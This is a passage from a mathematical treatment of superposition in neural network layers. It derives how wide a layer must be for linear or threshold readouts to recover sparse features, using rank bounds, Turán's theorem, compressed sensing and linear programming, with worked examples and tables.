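A uniform error bound rules out this kind of shrinking, because it keeps every entry of M within ε of the identity's. Every gain then exceeds 1 − ε, and the ratio of interference to gain is below ε/(1 − ε). Since some ratio is at least ρ, the error ε must be at least

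ρ/(1 + ρ)

For the triangle this is 1/3, which is the best error found earlier for one active feature without a constant. In a large layer, ρ/(1 + ρ) is nearly ρ, so without a constant the error cannot fall much below 1/√d even if only one feature is active at a time.

### From the floor to a quadratic cost

The same floor is why the width must grow with the square of s. If we divide each row of M by its gain, at least one row has a root-mean-square interference of at least ρ. Let T be the sum of the s largest absolute entries in that row. The remaining entries are at most T/s in size, and they make up almost the whole row when m is much larger than s². So T/s cannot be much smaller than ρ, and T is at least about sρ.

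If features can be negative as well as positive, some input makes those s contributions add up. The error must then satisfy, approximately,

ε/(1 − ε) ≥ sρ ≈ s/√d

For an error below 0.1, the left-hand side is at most 1/9. A layer with far more features than neurons can therefore have at most about √d/9 features active at once. That is 11 features in a layer of 10,000 neurons and 7 in a layer of 4,096, the largest width among the dictionaries that Borobia and colleagues measured. If feature values are never negative, positive and negative entries in a row can't push the error in the same direction, which at most doubles these limits.

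For a million features of either sign, ten of them active, and an error of 0.1, the calculation gives a minimum of about 8,000 neurons for any linear readout. The polynomial construction uses 44,521, so the smallest possible width is between the two.

### The lower bound with the logarithm

Once m is much larger than d, the floor is practically the same for a million features as for a trillion. Garg and colleagues prove a lower bound that grows with the number of features, and their proof also shows where the harmful interference comes from.

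The proof uses two consequences of the error bound. First, every gain exceeds 1 − ε. Second, if s other features are active at value 1, their combined interference in the reading of an absent feature is below ε in size. The second rules out any row of M with 2s off-diagonal entries larger than ε/s in absolute value. At least s of those entries would have the same sign, and activating the corresponding s features at value 1 would shift the reading by more than s × ε/s = ε. It remains to show that a layer that is too narrow must have such a row.

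For this they use a theorem about matrices that are close to the identity. Alon, in *Perturbed identity matrices have high rank*, considers an n × n matrix with ones on the diagonal and all other entries at most η in size, where η is at least 1/√n and less than 1/2. Its rank is at least

c log n / (η² log(1/η))

for a fixed positive number c. Alon's proof builds on the trace inequality behind the rank-trace floor, which shows that the rank exceeds n/2 if η is no larger than 1/√n. For a larger η, Alon raises every entry of the matrix to the power k. The ones stay at 1, and the other entries shrink to at most η^k. The rank may rise, but only to the number of ways of choosing k items from d + k − 1, where d is the original rank. When k is large enough for the trace inequality to apply to the new matrix, its high rank forces d to be large as well. If the matrix is not symmetric, as M often is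 not, averaging it with its transpose repairs this and at most doubles the rank.

Applying the theorem once to all of M guarantees only one large entry, and the resulting bound grows with log m but not with s. Garg and colleagues therefore apply it to every group of r = m/(4s + 1) features, keeping only the rows and columns of M that belong to the group. The smaller matrix still has rank at most d and gains above 1 − ε. If d is too small, this matrix must contain an off-diagonal entry larger than ε/s, so every group of r features includes a pair in which one feature interferes strongly with the reading of the other.

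We now draw a graph with one dot for each feature and a line between every such pair. Any r dots include at least two joined by a line. By Turán's theorem, the graph with the fewest lines that satisfies this condition divides the dots into r − 1 groups of nearly equal size and joins every pair within a group. Each group has a little over 4s + 1 members, so each dot has at least about 4s lines. That graph has at least 2sm lines in total, so ours does too. Each line corresponds to at least one large entry of M, so at least one of the m rows has 2s or more large entries, and the pigeonhole argument applies.

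With a million features and s = 10, r is about 24,400. If the layer is too narrow, every group of r features contains an interfering pair, so the graph has at least 20 million lines. Some feature then receives strong interference from at least 20 others, and at least ten of those shift its reading in the same direction.

Large interference is also widespread in a tightly packed layer. Malykhin (2024), in *On the structure of low-rank matrices that approximate the identity matrix*, considers matrices whose entries are all within 1/3 of the identity's. If d is at most a fixed multiple of log m, a fixed proportion of the m² entries must exceed a constant times 1/√d. This proportion and the constant depend only on the multiple. Malykhin also sketches another way to count large entries, which combines a rank bound with Turán's theorem.

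### Conditions on the lower bound

Garg and colleagues require ε to exceed √5 s^(3/2)/√m, so that Alon's theorem applies to each group of r features. For a million features and s = 10, this limit is 0.071, so ε can be 0.1 but not 0.05. Shi and colleagues restate the result for a fixed ε below 1/2, s between 2 and some multiple of log m, and a sufficiently large m. They have to exclude s = 1 because log s would be zero. When s is at least 2, an ε below 1/2 also keeps the relevant interference below half the gain, as Alon's theorem requires.

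The constant in the bound is unspecified, so the bound gives how the width must grow but not how many neurons a particular layer needs. At moderate sizes, the logarithm may not improve on the rank-trace floor. For example, with s = 10 and ε = 0.1, Alon's method uses the power k = 1 until m reaches about 2.7 billion, and with k = 1 it reduces to the trace inequality.

The proof also assumes that any s features can be active together at full strength. It doesn't use negative feature values, so the bound also covers Boolean features. Garg and colleagues prove a similar bound for Boolean features that only have to be recovered by thresholding. Many combinations of features never occur in real text, and a network can do better than this bound if features that interfere strongly are never active together.

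Accepting failures on a few inputs also lowers the cost. Vompa fixes the set of active features in advance and draws the feature vectors at random. Without noise, a width of

d = (2s/ε²) ln(2m/δ)

keeps all m readings within ε of their true values with probability at least 1 − δ. The width now grows with s instead of s², because contributions with random signs mostly cancel.

The table gives the widths for a million features, with δ = 0.01 where a probability is involved. The last row is for features that can take either sign.

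| Guarantee and method | 5 active, error 0.4 | 10 active, error 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Every input, random vectors (Garg and colleagues) | 10,074 | 644,724 |
| Every input, polynomial vectors (Nelson and colleagues) | 1,681 | 44,521 |
| One fixed active set, with 99% probability (Vompa) | 1,195 | 38,228 |
| Minimum for every input, from the rank-trace floor | 57 | 8,035 |

In the right-hand column, the polynomial vectors cover every input with only about a sixth more neurons than Vompa's formula requires for a fixed active set. The difference between s and s² describes how the required width grows with the number of active features, but at ten active features the choice of construction affects the width more.

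### Nonlinear readouts need less width

Compressed sensing shows how much of this width requirement is due to the weighted sum. Basis pursuit, the nonlinear search described earlier, exactly recovers every list with at most s nonzero feature values, and for some Φ it needs a width of only order s log(m/s). It works if Φ nearly preserves the length of every sufficiently sparse list. This condition is called the restricted isometry property, and suitable random matrices satisfy it.

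For m = 1,000,000 features and s = 10, s ln(m/s) is about 115, while s² ln m / ε² with ε = 0.1 is about 138,000. Neither number is a required width, because the constants are unknown, but doubling s roughly doubles the first and quadruples the second.

A nonlinear decoder, unlike a weighted sum, can remove the contributions of whichever other features are active. Orthogonal matching pursuit, one of the alternatives Vompa lists, starts with the feature that has the strongest linear reading. It fits that feature's contribution to the activation vector, subtracts it, and looks for the strongest reading in what is left. Each feature it finds correctly reduces the interference in the next search.

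ReLU and linear readouts differ even with two Boolean features on one neuron. Shi and colleagues give the features the vectors 1 and −1 and let each be active independently with probability p. Applying a ReLU to the activation recovers the first feature, and applying it to the negated activation recovers the second, with no error unless both features are active. As p falls, the ReLU readouts explain nearly all the variance of the features, while the best linear readout explains only half, however small p is. Poor performance by a linear probe is therefore weak evidence that a layer lacks a feature.

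Nonlinear decoding has its own minimum width, but only if it must be stable. One neuron with the feature vectors 1, 2, 4, 8, … can store any number of Boolean features, because every combination gives a different activation. But this needs unlimited precision, and with many features a tiny relative disturbance changes many of the decoded values. Do Ba, Indyk and colleagues (2011), in *Lower Bounds for Sparse Recovery*, therefore also consider lists that are only approximately sparse. They require the decoder's total absolute error to be at most a constant C times that of the best approximation with s nonzero entries. Every decoder that works from linear measurements then needs a width of at least order s log(m/s).

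Their proof for a fixed Φ compares volumes. They choose a large collection of lists, each with exactly s ones, such that any two differ in at least s positions. Around each list they place a small ball of perturbed lists. The images of two balls under Φ cannot overlap, because an activation vector in both images would have to decode to something close to both lists. All the images also fit inside the image of one larger ball. In d dimensions, enlarging a ball by a fixed factor multiplies its volume by that factor to the power d, so the collection has at most (4 + 2C)^d lists. The logarithm of the collection's size is of order s log(m/s), so d must be at least of this order.

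Low pairwise overlap between feature vectors is not a substitute for the restricted isometry property. Shi and colleagues point out that the triangle's vectors are as far apart as three vectors in a plane can be, yet they still cancel when all three features are active. Conversely, high coherence does not prove that recovery fails. Using coherence alone, one can prove recovery for only about √d active features, while restricted isometry gives guarantees for many more.

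### What the bounds imply about angles

The lower bound restricts the products of readout vectors with feature vectors, so the angles between the feature vectors remain largely unrestricted. Garg and colleagues prove this with the construction described earlier, which adds λ times one fixed vector to every feature vector and λ times another fixed vector to every readout vector.

The paper's proof draws the two fixed vectors from the same nearly perpendicular collection as the others. To keep the error below ε, the coherence must then be smaller by a factor of (1 + λ)², and the width grows by a factor of (1 + λ)⁴, which is 256 for λ = 3. (The paper at one point prints 1 + λ² in place of (1 + λ)², but the width it states uses the correct factor.) This growth can be avoided by pointing the two fixed vectors along two additional dimensions, perpendicular to everything else, which leaves M unchanged.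 Two extra neurons are therefore enough to make all the feature vectors nearly parallel without affecting any reading.

The remaining cost is the greater length of the vectors, because a longer readout amplifies any random noise in the activations.

A limit on length restores part of the familiar picture. Suppose that no feature vector or readout is longer than γ, where γ is at least 1. The gain of feature i exceeds 1 − ε, so the cosine between φ_i and r_i is at least

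(1 − ε)/γ²

The argument of Garg and colleagues then bounds the cosine between two different feature vectors, in absolute value, by

εγ²/(1 − ε)² + √(1 − (1 − ε)²/γ⁴)

The first denominator in the paper is 1 − ε, but the lengths in its proof justify only (1 − ε)². The same bound applies to two readouts.

Even with γ = 1, these limits are loose unless the error is very small. At ε = 0.01, a readout lies within about 8 degrees of its feature vector, and two feature vectors have a cosine of at most 0.15. At ε = 0.1, the readout can be 26 degrees away, and two feature vectors can have a cosine as high as 0.56. At ε = 0.4, the bound on that cosine exceeds 1, so it rules out nothing. The bound also exceeds 1 at ε = 0.1 if vectors may have length 2.

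## How wide a layer must be for threshold recovery

If thresholds must detect every Boolean feature on every input with at most s active features, the required width still grows roughly with s², so asking for yes-or-no decisions instead of estimates does not by itself allow a much narrower layer. The layer can be much narrower if errors on a few inputs are acceptable. With random feature vectors and random sets of active features, a width of order s log m is then enough.

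### Thresholds that work on every input

Whether a given readout has a working threshold depends on a single row of the interference matrix M. An absent feature i gets its highest reading when the s features with the largest positive entries in row i are active. When feature i is present, it gets its lowest reading if the s − 1 features with the most negative entries are active too. A threshold fits between these two readings exactly when

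(sum of the s largest positive entries) + (sum of the sizes of the s − 1 most negative entries) < M_ii

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) proves this for layers in which each feature vector is its own readout, and the same reasoning works for any row of M. In the triangle, the gain is 1 and both other entries are −1/2. The left-hand side is 1/2 for s = 2 and 1 for s = 3, so thresholds work with up to two active features but not three, as found earlier.

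Garg and colleagues prove that threshold recovery requires almost the same width as achieving a constant uniform error. If s is below √m and thresholds recover every feature on every input, the width is at least of order (s²/log s) log(m/s). A width of order s² log m is enough, because a cut-off of 1/2 recovers every feature correctly when the uniform error is below 1/2.

The proof begins by scaling each readout to a gain of 1. This is possible because the gain is positive: the reading must exceed the threshold when the feature is active alone, but not when the input is empty and the reading is 0. If the layer is too narrow, the earlier argument from Alon's and Turán's theorems shows that some row of M has 2s off-diagonal entries larger than 1/s in absolute value. At least s of these entries have the same sign. If they are positive, activating s of the corresponding features raises the reading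 for the row's own feature above 1, and therefore above its threshold, even though that feature is absent.

The printed proof does not cover the case where the entries are negative, which needs a small repair. Only s − 1 other features can be active alongside feature i, which guarantees only that its reading falls below 1/s, so a threshold close to 0 might still detect it. Looking instead for entries larger than 1/(s − 1) in absolute value closes this gap for s of at least 4. The s − 1 negative contributions then sum to less than −1, so the reading of the present feature falls below that of the empty input, and no threshold can classify both correctly. This change weakens the bound by only a constant factor.

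Alon's theorem also needs m to be larger than about 4s³, which is stricter than the stated condition s < √m. With a million features, it covers about 60 active features instead of 1,000. The trace inequality from the previous section handles the rest. If the gains are 1 and thresholds work, the s − 1 largest off-diagonal entries in a row have sizes that add up to less than 1. Their squares also add up to less than 1, and every remaining entry is smaller than 1/(s − 1). Including the diagonal, the squares in each row therefore add up to less than 2 + m/(s − 1)², and the trace inequality gives

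d > (s − 1)² / (1 + 2(s − 1)²/m)

For s below √m, this is more than (s − 1)²/3. In the range that Alon's theorem does not cover, log(m/s) is at most a constant multiple of log s, so the bound has the order stated in the theorem.

Garg and colleagues obtain the same lower bound for readouts that add a constant and apply an increasing activation function, because, as shown earlier, neither step can reverse the order of two scores. Their result covers decisions that each depend on one weighted sum. They leave open how much a two-layer decoder, which can combine many sums for each decision, would help.

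### What a threshold saves at moderate sizes

The constants can still improve. The polynomial vectors of Nelson and colleagues have no negative entries, so interference between them is never negative and can only cause false alarms. With 23 blocks of 23 neurons and polynomials of degree at most 4, two different vectors have an inner product of at most 4/23. Five active features raise the reading of an absent feature to at most 20/23, while an active feature reads at least 1. A layer of 529 neurons can therefore classify all 6.4 million features correctly on every input with at most five active, using any cut-off from 20/23 up to but not including 1. The same kind of vector needed 1,681 neurons for a uniform error of 0.4.

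Most of this saving is available even if we still want to estimate the feature values. If we subtract 10/23 from every reading, the largest error on these Boolean features is 10/23, or about 0.43. So the 529 neurons also give a uniform error below 1/2, provided the readout may include a constant and no feature is negative.

### Random inputs

Suppose that the feature vectors are random, with lengths close to 1, and that s features chosen independently of them are active. The inner product of two such vectors has mean 0 and variance 1/d. When we read an absent feature, the interference is a sum of s of these inner products, with random signs. Its variance is s/d, so its typical size is √(s/d).

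Put the cut-off at 1/2, midway between the true values. If the interference is approximately normal, it exceeds 1/2 with a probability of at most exp(−d/(8s)). The expected number of false alarms among m features is then at most m exp(−d/(8s)), which equals 1 at

d = 8 s ln m

For a million features with five active, this is about 550 neurons. The earlier formula for random vectors gave about 10,000 neurons for a uniform error of 0.4 on every input.

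The estimate is asymptotic. *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), cited earlier by the title of its appendix, *The Ball and the Box*, proves that 8 s ln m is a sharp threshold for Gaussian feature vectors as s and m/s grow. In that limit, the probability that all decisions are right approaches 1 if the width is any fixed percentage above the threshold, while an error is almost certain if it is any fixed percentage below. Five active features are far from that limit. At 553 neurons, the expected number of false alarms is about 0.1, so all million decisions are right on at least 90% of draws.

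Vompa's formula for a fixed active set gives a guarantee at finite sizes. With an allowed error of 1/2, the required width is 8 s ln(2m/δ), which has the same constant. For a failure probability δ of 1%, this is 765 neurons.

The next table compares the midpoint estimate with threshold recovery on every input, again for a million features. The minimum is the bound from the trace inequality, and the polynomial widths come from the construction with non-negative vectors.

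| Active features | Every input: minimum | Every input: polynomial vectors | Random inputs: 8 s ln m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16 | 529 | 553 |
| 10 | 81 | 1,369 | 1,105 |
| 50 | 2,390 | 10,201 | 5,526 |
| 200 | 36,695 | 160,801 | 22,105 |

With five active features, well-chosen vectors allow threshold recovery on every input with fewer neurons than the midpoint estimate gives for random vectors on most inputs. With 200, the estimate for random inputs is below the minimum number of neurons needed to handle every input, whatever vectors and readouts are used.

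The layer can be much narrower if only a typical decision has to be right. Li and colleagues prove that the fraction of wrong decisions tends to zero whenever d/s grows without limit, regardless of the number of features. At 22 neurons per active feature, or 110 for five active features, a decision about an absent feature is wrong about 1% of the time. With a million features, however, that means about 10,000 false positives per input.

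Before this calculation was used in interpretability, theorists modelling how a brain might store a set of symbols as the sum of their activity patterns treated this interference, which they called crosstalk, as noise that limits memory. They calculated that such a memory can hold about half a bit per neuron. Specifying which five of a million features are active takes about 93 bits, so the 553 neurons above hold about 0.17 bits each.

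### One fixed matrix

These probabilities are averages over random feature matrices. Ivanitskiy and colleagues instead fix the matrix and randomise only the input, with each feature active independently with the same probability. They give each feature its own threshold, which is 1/2 plus the average interference from the other features. Suppose that the feature vectors have length 1 and form a tight frame, which means that they cover all directions of the space evenly. If their coherence is μ, all decisions are right with a probability of at least 1 − δ whenever the average number of active features is at most

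d × (1/(8 ln(2m/δ)) − μ/6)

Without the coherence term, this is the same as Vompa's width. So if μ is well below 1/log m, the order d/log m does not depend on averaging over matrices.

At moderate sizes, the coherence term weakens the result considerably. With a million features and δ = 1%, the formula allows no active features unless μ is below about 0.039. The largest inner product among a million random vectors is about 7/√d, so random vectors meet this condition only in layers with more than about 32,000 neurons. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so threshold recovery may still work in a narrower layer.

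The worst case for a fixed matrix is much more restrictive. Ivanitskiy and colleagues calculate it exactly for equiangular tight frames, whose inner products all have the smallest size that the Welch bound allows. When m is much larger than d, thresholds work on every input with up to about √d/2 active features, which is about 50 in a layer of 10,000 neurons.

### The exact law of the readings

Li and colleagues give the exact joint distribution of all m readings when the feature vectors are Gaussian. In this setting, the vectors' entries are independent normal variables with variance 1/d, exactly s features are active, and each feature is read out using its own vector.

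The derivation treats the activation vector a as known. The vectors of absent features played no part in forming a, so their readings are independent normal numbers with variance |a|²/d. The vectors of active features have to add up to a. Each therefore equals a/s plus a random remainder, and the remainders cancel in the sum. It follows that the active readings have an average of exactly |a|²/s, which we can call H. Altogether,

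reading of active feature i = H + σ(Z_i − Z̄)

reading of absent feature j = σW_j

where σ = √(sH/d), the Z_i and W_j are independent standard normal numbers, and Z̄ is the average of the Z_i. In a wide layer, H is close to 1.

This law shows where the best cut-off lies. The largest of N independent standard normal numbers is close to √(2 ln N). The highest absent reading is therefore near √(s/d) λ₀, with λ₀ = √(2 ln(m − s)), and the lowest active reading is near 1 − √(s/d) λ₁, with λ₁ = √(2 ln s). Absent features greatly outnumber active ones, so λ₀ is the larger of the two and the cut-off should be above 1/2. Some cut-off separates the two groups when

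d > s(λ₁ + λ₀)²

If ln s is negligible compared with ln m, the right-hand side approaches 2 s ln m, a quarter of the width needed with the cut-off at the midpoint. For a fixed width, moving the cut-off from the midpoint raises the possible number of features to the fourth power. In the same limit, basis pursuit also needs about 2 s ln m measurements to recover a typical non-negative sparse list. So the large advantage of nonlinear decoding can disappear for yes-or-no features on random inputs.

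### When one bad reading spoils many answers

For single features, making the expected number of errors vanish takes the same width, to first order, as making every decision right with high probability. The two widths differ when many decisions depend on the same reading. Li and colleagues study this case with the pair-detecting units mentioned earlier, which compute pairwise AND. Each unit adds the two features' readings and compares the total with 3/2. Without interference, the total is 0, 1 or 2.

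The critical pairs have one active and one absent feature. All of them are right if the highest active reading and the highest absent reading add up to less than 3/2. These readings are near 1 + √(s/d) λ₁ and √(s/d) λ₀, so the condition is

d > 4s(λ₁ + λ₀)²

To calculate the expected number of errors, we can treat each pair separately. There are s(m − s) critical pairs, and the interference in each total has a variance of about 2s/d. The expected number of errors among them vanishes when the largest of that many *independent* totals would stay below 3/2, which gives

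d > 8s(λ₁² + λ₀²)

This width is larger than the first whenever λ₀ exceeds λ₁, and it approaches twice the first as λ₀/λ₁ grows. The extra width guards against the rare draws described earlier, in which one unusually high active reading makes many answers wrong.

The paper's title refers to a picture of this difference. The picture shows each critical pair as a point whose coordinates are the deviations of its active and absent readings. If the pairs were independent, these points would fill a disc. The actual pairs share readings, and their points fill a rectangle inside the disc. The expected number depends on how far the disc reaches towards the error line, while the probability that all answers are right depends on the rectangle.

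Moving the cut-off helps here too. Li and colleagues find the following widths, in units of s ln m, when ln s is negligible compared with ln m:

| Requirement for all pairs | Cut-off at 3/2 | Best cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of errors approaches 0 | 16 | 4 |
| Probability of no errors approaches 1 | 8 | 2 |

The constants differ much less when m is a small power of s. If ln m / ln s is close to 1, all four widths are about 32 s ln s.

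The exact law makes it possible to test these predictions without building a feature matrix, because each simulated draw needs only H, the s active readings and the few most extreme absent ones. For the earlier example with 1,024 active features among about 10¹², the predicted width for the best cut-off is 273,387 neurons. At 1.35 times that width, a cut-off that balances false alarms and misses classified every pair correctly in 3,984 of 4,096 draws. A cut-off chosen to minimise the expected number of errors did so in 3,912 draws, and a cut-off of 3/2 did so in only two. Detecting single features is much easier. At 0.6 times the predicted width, single-feature detection succeeded in 4,056 draws, while none of the cut-offs for pairs succeeded in any.

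As reported earlier, the balanced cut-off gave at least one wrong answer in 85% of draws at the predicted width. A more detailed calculation by Li and colleagues gives the same percentage, because the formula marks the width at which success starts to become likely. By that calculation, 99% success with 1,024 active features requires 1.54 times the formula's width. If m = s⁴, this factor falls slowly, from 2.20 with 64 active features to 1.22 with about a million. A width chosen with such a formula therefore needs a substantial margin. It is also an open question whether the results for getting all pairs right hold for non-Gaussian vectors, such as random signs.

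### Noise and features that nobody reads

Activations may also contain something other than the listed features. Vompa adds independent noise to every neuron and divides the allowed error ε between the two sources, with a share α for noise and 1 − α for interference. The width must then be at least

d = 2s/((1 − α)²ε²) × ln(2m/δ)

where δ is now the failure probability for interference alone. The tolerable noise in each neuron is proportional to αε/√(ln(2m/δ′)), where δ′ is the failure probability for noise. It shrinks very slowly as the number of features grows. It does not depend on the width, because a readout of length 1 picks up the same amount of noise in a wide layer as in a narrow one.

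For a million features, five of them active, with an allowed error of 1/2 split equally between interference and noise and a total failure probability of 1%, the interference formula gives about 3,170 neurons. Normally distributed noise can then have a standard deviation of up to 0.04 in each neuron. At that level, the noise vector over the whole layer is about as long as the activation vector, but a single readout can tolerate it because it averages out noise from many neurons.

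The fixed split requires more neurons than necessary, however, because interference and noise rarely reach their limits together. Vompa points out that their variances add, so one can be larger when the other is smaller. Bounding the combined variance, s/d plus the noise variance, reduces the required width from 3,170 neurons to about 1,000.

A related result by Li and colleagues covers active features in the layer that are not being read. If this unread content is random, independent of the features of interest and has squared length v², then s + v² replaces s as the factor in front of every width formula. The logarithms still depend only on the features of interest. If only a quarter of a layer's active features are of interest, the required width is four times what it would be without the others. With five features active out of a million of interest, the midpoint estimate would rise from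 about 550 neurons to about 2,200. The best cut-off also changes, and one based only on the features of interest would be too close to the midpoint.

Vompa compared the failure rates predicted by a normal approximation of the interference with those observed in simulations of up to 4,096 randomly drawn feature vectors in up to 512 dimensions, with 40,000 trials for each setting. The two rates converged as failures became rare. Vompa describes the link to the workings of language models as speculative.

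### Two adversaries

Li and colleagues warn that reliability on random inputs is not robustness, and they describe two adversaries who can exploit the difference.

The first adversary knows the feature vectors and chooses which features are active. To trigger a false alarm for an absent feature, it activates the s features whose vectors align best with that feature's readout. In a layer of 553 random dimensions with a million features, the best five each add about 0.2, so the readout is about 1, as it would be if the feature were present. Random inputs almost never contain such a combination. For pairwise AND with the cut-off at 3/2, protecting against this adversary raises the required width from order s log m to order s² log m.

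The second adversary changes the activation vector slightly, without changing the features. Adding half of a unit-length readout vector to the activations raises that vector's reading by 1/2, which can be enough to turn a correct "no" into a "yes". The activation vector is about √s long, or 32 when 1,024 features are active, so this change is less than 2% of its length. The relative change needed shrinks as more features become active.

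A guarantee for every admissible input stops an adversary who chooses the input, but it may not stop one who alters the activation vector, because the altered vector may not correspond to any admissible input. Protection against the second adversary depends on the margin around the cut-off. If the uniform error is ε and the readouts have length 1, no change to the activation vector shorter than 1/2 − ε can alter a decision at the cut-off 1/2. Threshold recovery alone does not guarantee a minimum margin, since the gap between the two groups of readings can be arbitrarily small.

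## Measuring the error of a given readout

A layer's feature matrix Φ and a readout matrix R are enough to compute the largest error that any admissible input causes. Each feature's reading depends on a single row of the interference matrix M = RΦ, and sorting that row identifies the worst inputs for that feature. Checking the inputs one by one would be impractical, because 1,000 features with at most five active already allow about eight trillion of them.

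### Sorting a row

To test feature i, set its gain M_ii aside and sort the other entries of row i. Let P_k be the sum of the k largest positive entries, and N_k the sum of the absolute values of the k most negative ones. If the row has fewer than k entries of one sign, add up all of them. With a constant c in the reading and at most s active Boolean features, the extreme readings are:

| Feature i | True value | Lowest reading | Highest reading |
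|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | 0 | c − N_s | c + P_s |
| Active | 1 | c + M_ii − N_(s−1) | c + M_ii + P_(s−1) |

As before, at most s − 1 other features can interfere with an active one. A feature's worst-case error is the largest difference between a reading in the table and the true value in the same row. The uniform error ε is the largest of these errors over all m features. The result is exact because each extreme reading occurs for some admissible input.

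Graded features with values between 0 and 1 have the same uniform error as binary features. For a fixed set of active features, the error changes linearly with each feature's value, so it is largest when every value is 0 or 1. If values can range from −1 to 1 and the reading has no constant term, the uniform error is the sum of the s largest absolute entries in row i of M − I, where I is the identity matrix.

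The constant shifts all the readings equally, so the condition for a cut-off that works on every input is the one from the previous section:

P_s + N_(s−1) < M_ii

If something else in the layer can shift the reading by up to ν in either direction, the left-hand side grows by 2ν.

For example, suppose a row has a gain of 1 and its other entries are 0.10, 0.08, 0.05, 0.02, −0.25, −0.30 and −0.35. With at most three active features and no constant, P₃ is 0.23, N₂ is 0.65 and N₃ is 0.90. The readings run from −0.90 to 0.23 when the feature is absent, and from 0.35 to 1.18 when it is active. A cut-off of 0.29 therefore classifies every input correctly, even though the worst-case error is 0.90. The usual cut-off of 1/2 would miss the feature on some inputs. Adding a constant of 0.335 reduces the worst-case error to 0.565, and choosing the best scale as well reduces it only to 0.452.

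Sorting the entries once is enough to check every s, because s changes only the number of entries in each sum. With four active features, P₄ + N₃ is 1.15, so no cut-off works for this readout. A cut-off might still work for another readout of the same feature.

Compressed sensing has an older version of this test that ignores signs. It uses the Babel function, whose value at k is the largest sum of k absolute off-diagonal entries in any row when unit-length feature vectors serve as their own readouts. Rauhut, Schnass and Vandergheynst, in *Compressed Sensing and Redundant Dictionaries*, show that thresholding finds the s active features if the Babel function at s plus the Babel function at s − 1 is below the ratio of the weakest active strength to the strongest. For Boolean features this ratio is 1. In the example row, the sum reaches 0.65 + 0.35 = 1 for two active features, so the test guarantees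 success with only one. It is stricter because it also covers features that can be negative, which turn a negative entry into positive interference.

The Babel function is more informative than coherence. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses it to assess learned dictionaries because one large overlap among many small ones can make coherence misleadingly high. If a feature has an overlap of 0.9 with one other feature and close to zero with the rest, the coherence bound for ten active features is 9, but the actual interference is at most about 0.9.

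Sorting assumes that any s features can be active together. It may overstate the error if some features exclude one another, such as a black stone and a white stone on the same square. If the features form groups in which at most one can be active, we can make the result exact again by keeping only the largest positive entry of each group for P_k and only the most negative for N_k. For the readings of an active feature, we also leave out the other features in its group.

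With 65,536 features, the full matrix M has 4.3 billion entries, but a program can compute a batch of rows, sort them and discard them before computing the next batch. Computing the sum of all squared interference entries takes even less computation. Borobia and colleagues scale every readout to a gain of 1 and obtain this sum by subtracting m from the trace of (RᵀR)(ΦΦᵀ), a product of two d × d matrices.

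### The least interference a feature can have

Sorting measures the error of one readout but doesn't show how much lower another readout's error could be. Squared interference has an exact minimum among readouts r with a gain of 1 on feature i. It is the sum of the squares of r's responses to all the other features, and it is proportional to the mean-square interference if those features vary independently around zero with equal variance.

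Let K = ΦΦᵀ, a d × d matrix, and assume that the feature vectors span all d dimensions, so that K has an inverse. The squared responses of r to all m features add up to rᵀKr. The leverage of feature i is

h_i = φ_iᵀK⁻¹φ_i

Because the gain r · φ_i is 1, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

1 = (r · φ_i)² ≤ (rᵀKr)(φ_iᵀK⁻¹φ_i) = (rᵀKr) h_i

So rᵀKr is at least 1/h_i. The feature's own response accounts for 1 of this, which leaves a squared interference of at least

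1/h_i − 1

The readout r_i = K⁻¹φ_i/h_i is the only one that reaches this minimum. Borobia and colleagues point out that the same calculation has been known in array processing since 1969. There it gives the best way to combine the readings of many sensors to pick out a signal from one direction.

Leverage lies between 0 and 1, and a feature with leverage 1 has a readout with no interference. The m leverages sum to the trace of K⁻¹ΦΦᵀ, which is d, so with 16 features per neuron the average leverage is 1/16. A feature with this leverage has a squared interference of at least 15, usually spread over many small entries.

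In the earlier example with three features in the plane, the feature vectors are (1, 0) for *cat*, (0.6, 0.8) for *happy* and (0, −1) for *question*. Their leverages are 0.82, 0.50 and 0.68, which add up to 2, the number of dimensions. The least squared interference is about 0.22 for *cat*, 1 for *happy* and 0.47 for *question*. *Happy* has the lowest leverage because its vector overlaps strongly with both of the others.

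### Choosing the readout

The simplest choice is the transpose, R = Φᵀ, which uses each feature vector as its own readout. Vompa calls this a matched filter, a term from signal processing. If the feature vectors have length 1, so does every readout, and no shorter readout has a gain of 1. Among readouts with a gain of 1, the transpose therefore amplifies noise the least when the noise is independent and equally strong in every neuron. But it does not adjust for the other features.

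The gain-calibrated pseudoinverse does adjust for them. Its rows are the readouts K⁻¹φ_i/h_i from the previous calculation, so it minimises squared interference at a gain of 1. The ordinary pseudoinverse, ΦᵀK⁻¹, has rows in the same directions, but their gain is only h_i. It minimises the sum of all squared differences between M and the identity, in which a low gain is penalised in the same way as interference.

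To minimise the worst-case error itself, we choose r and c so that the largest of the four errors in the table of extreme readings is as small as possible. This is a linear programme, a problem with a linear objective and linear constraints, which standard software solves exactly. At first sight it needs a constraint for every choice of k interfering features. But P_k also equals the smallest value, over all t ≥ 0, of

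kt + (the sum of max(M_ij − t, 0) over all other features j)

so one extra variable t and one more for each feature are enough. The same method works for N_k.

Juditsky and Nemirovski (2010), in *Accuracy guarantees for ℓ1-recovery*, solve a simpler programme for each feature i, minimising the largest absolute entry in row i of M − I. If the minimum is γ, the feature's error is at most sγ when s features are active. They use the resulting matrix to certify nonlinear decoders, but it is also a readout matrix. When at most one feature is active and the readout has no constant, γ is the smallest possible worst-case error.

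Linear programming also supplies a proof that the minimum cannot be lower. Take any list x of feature values for which Φx = 0. Every readout then gives 0, so the errors it makes on x must cancel x_i exactly. If no entry in row i of M − I exceeds γ in size, these errors add up to at most γ times the sum of the absolute values in x, which gives

γ ≥ |x_i| / (|x₁| + … + |x_m|)

For *cat*, *happy* and *question*, the list x = (−0.6, 1, 0.8) satisfies Φx = 0, so γ for *cat* is at least 0.6/2.4 = 0.25. The readout (0.75, −0.25) achieves this bound, with a gain of 0.75 and interference of 0.25 from each of the other two features.

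The next table compares four readouts of *cat*, none of which has a constant. It gives the squared interference after scaling the gain to 1.

| Readout of *cat* | Vector | Squared interference | Error, at most 1 active | Error, at most 2 active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transpose | (1, 0) | 0.360 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| Calibrated pseudoinverse | (1, −0.293) | 0.220 | 0.366 | 0.659 |
| Least worst-case error, 1 active | (0.75, −0.25) | 0.222 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
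| Least worst-case error, 2 active | (0.625, 0) | 0.360 | 0.375 | 0.375 |

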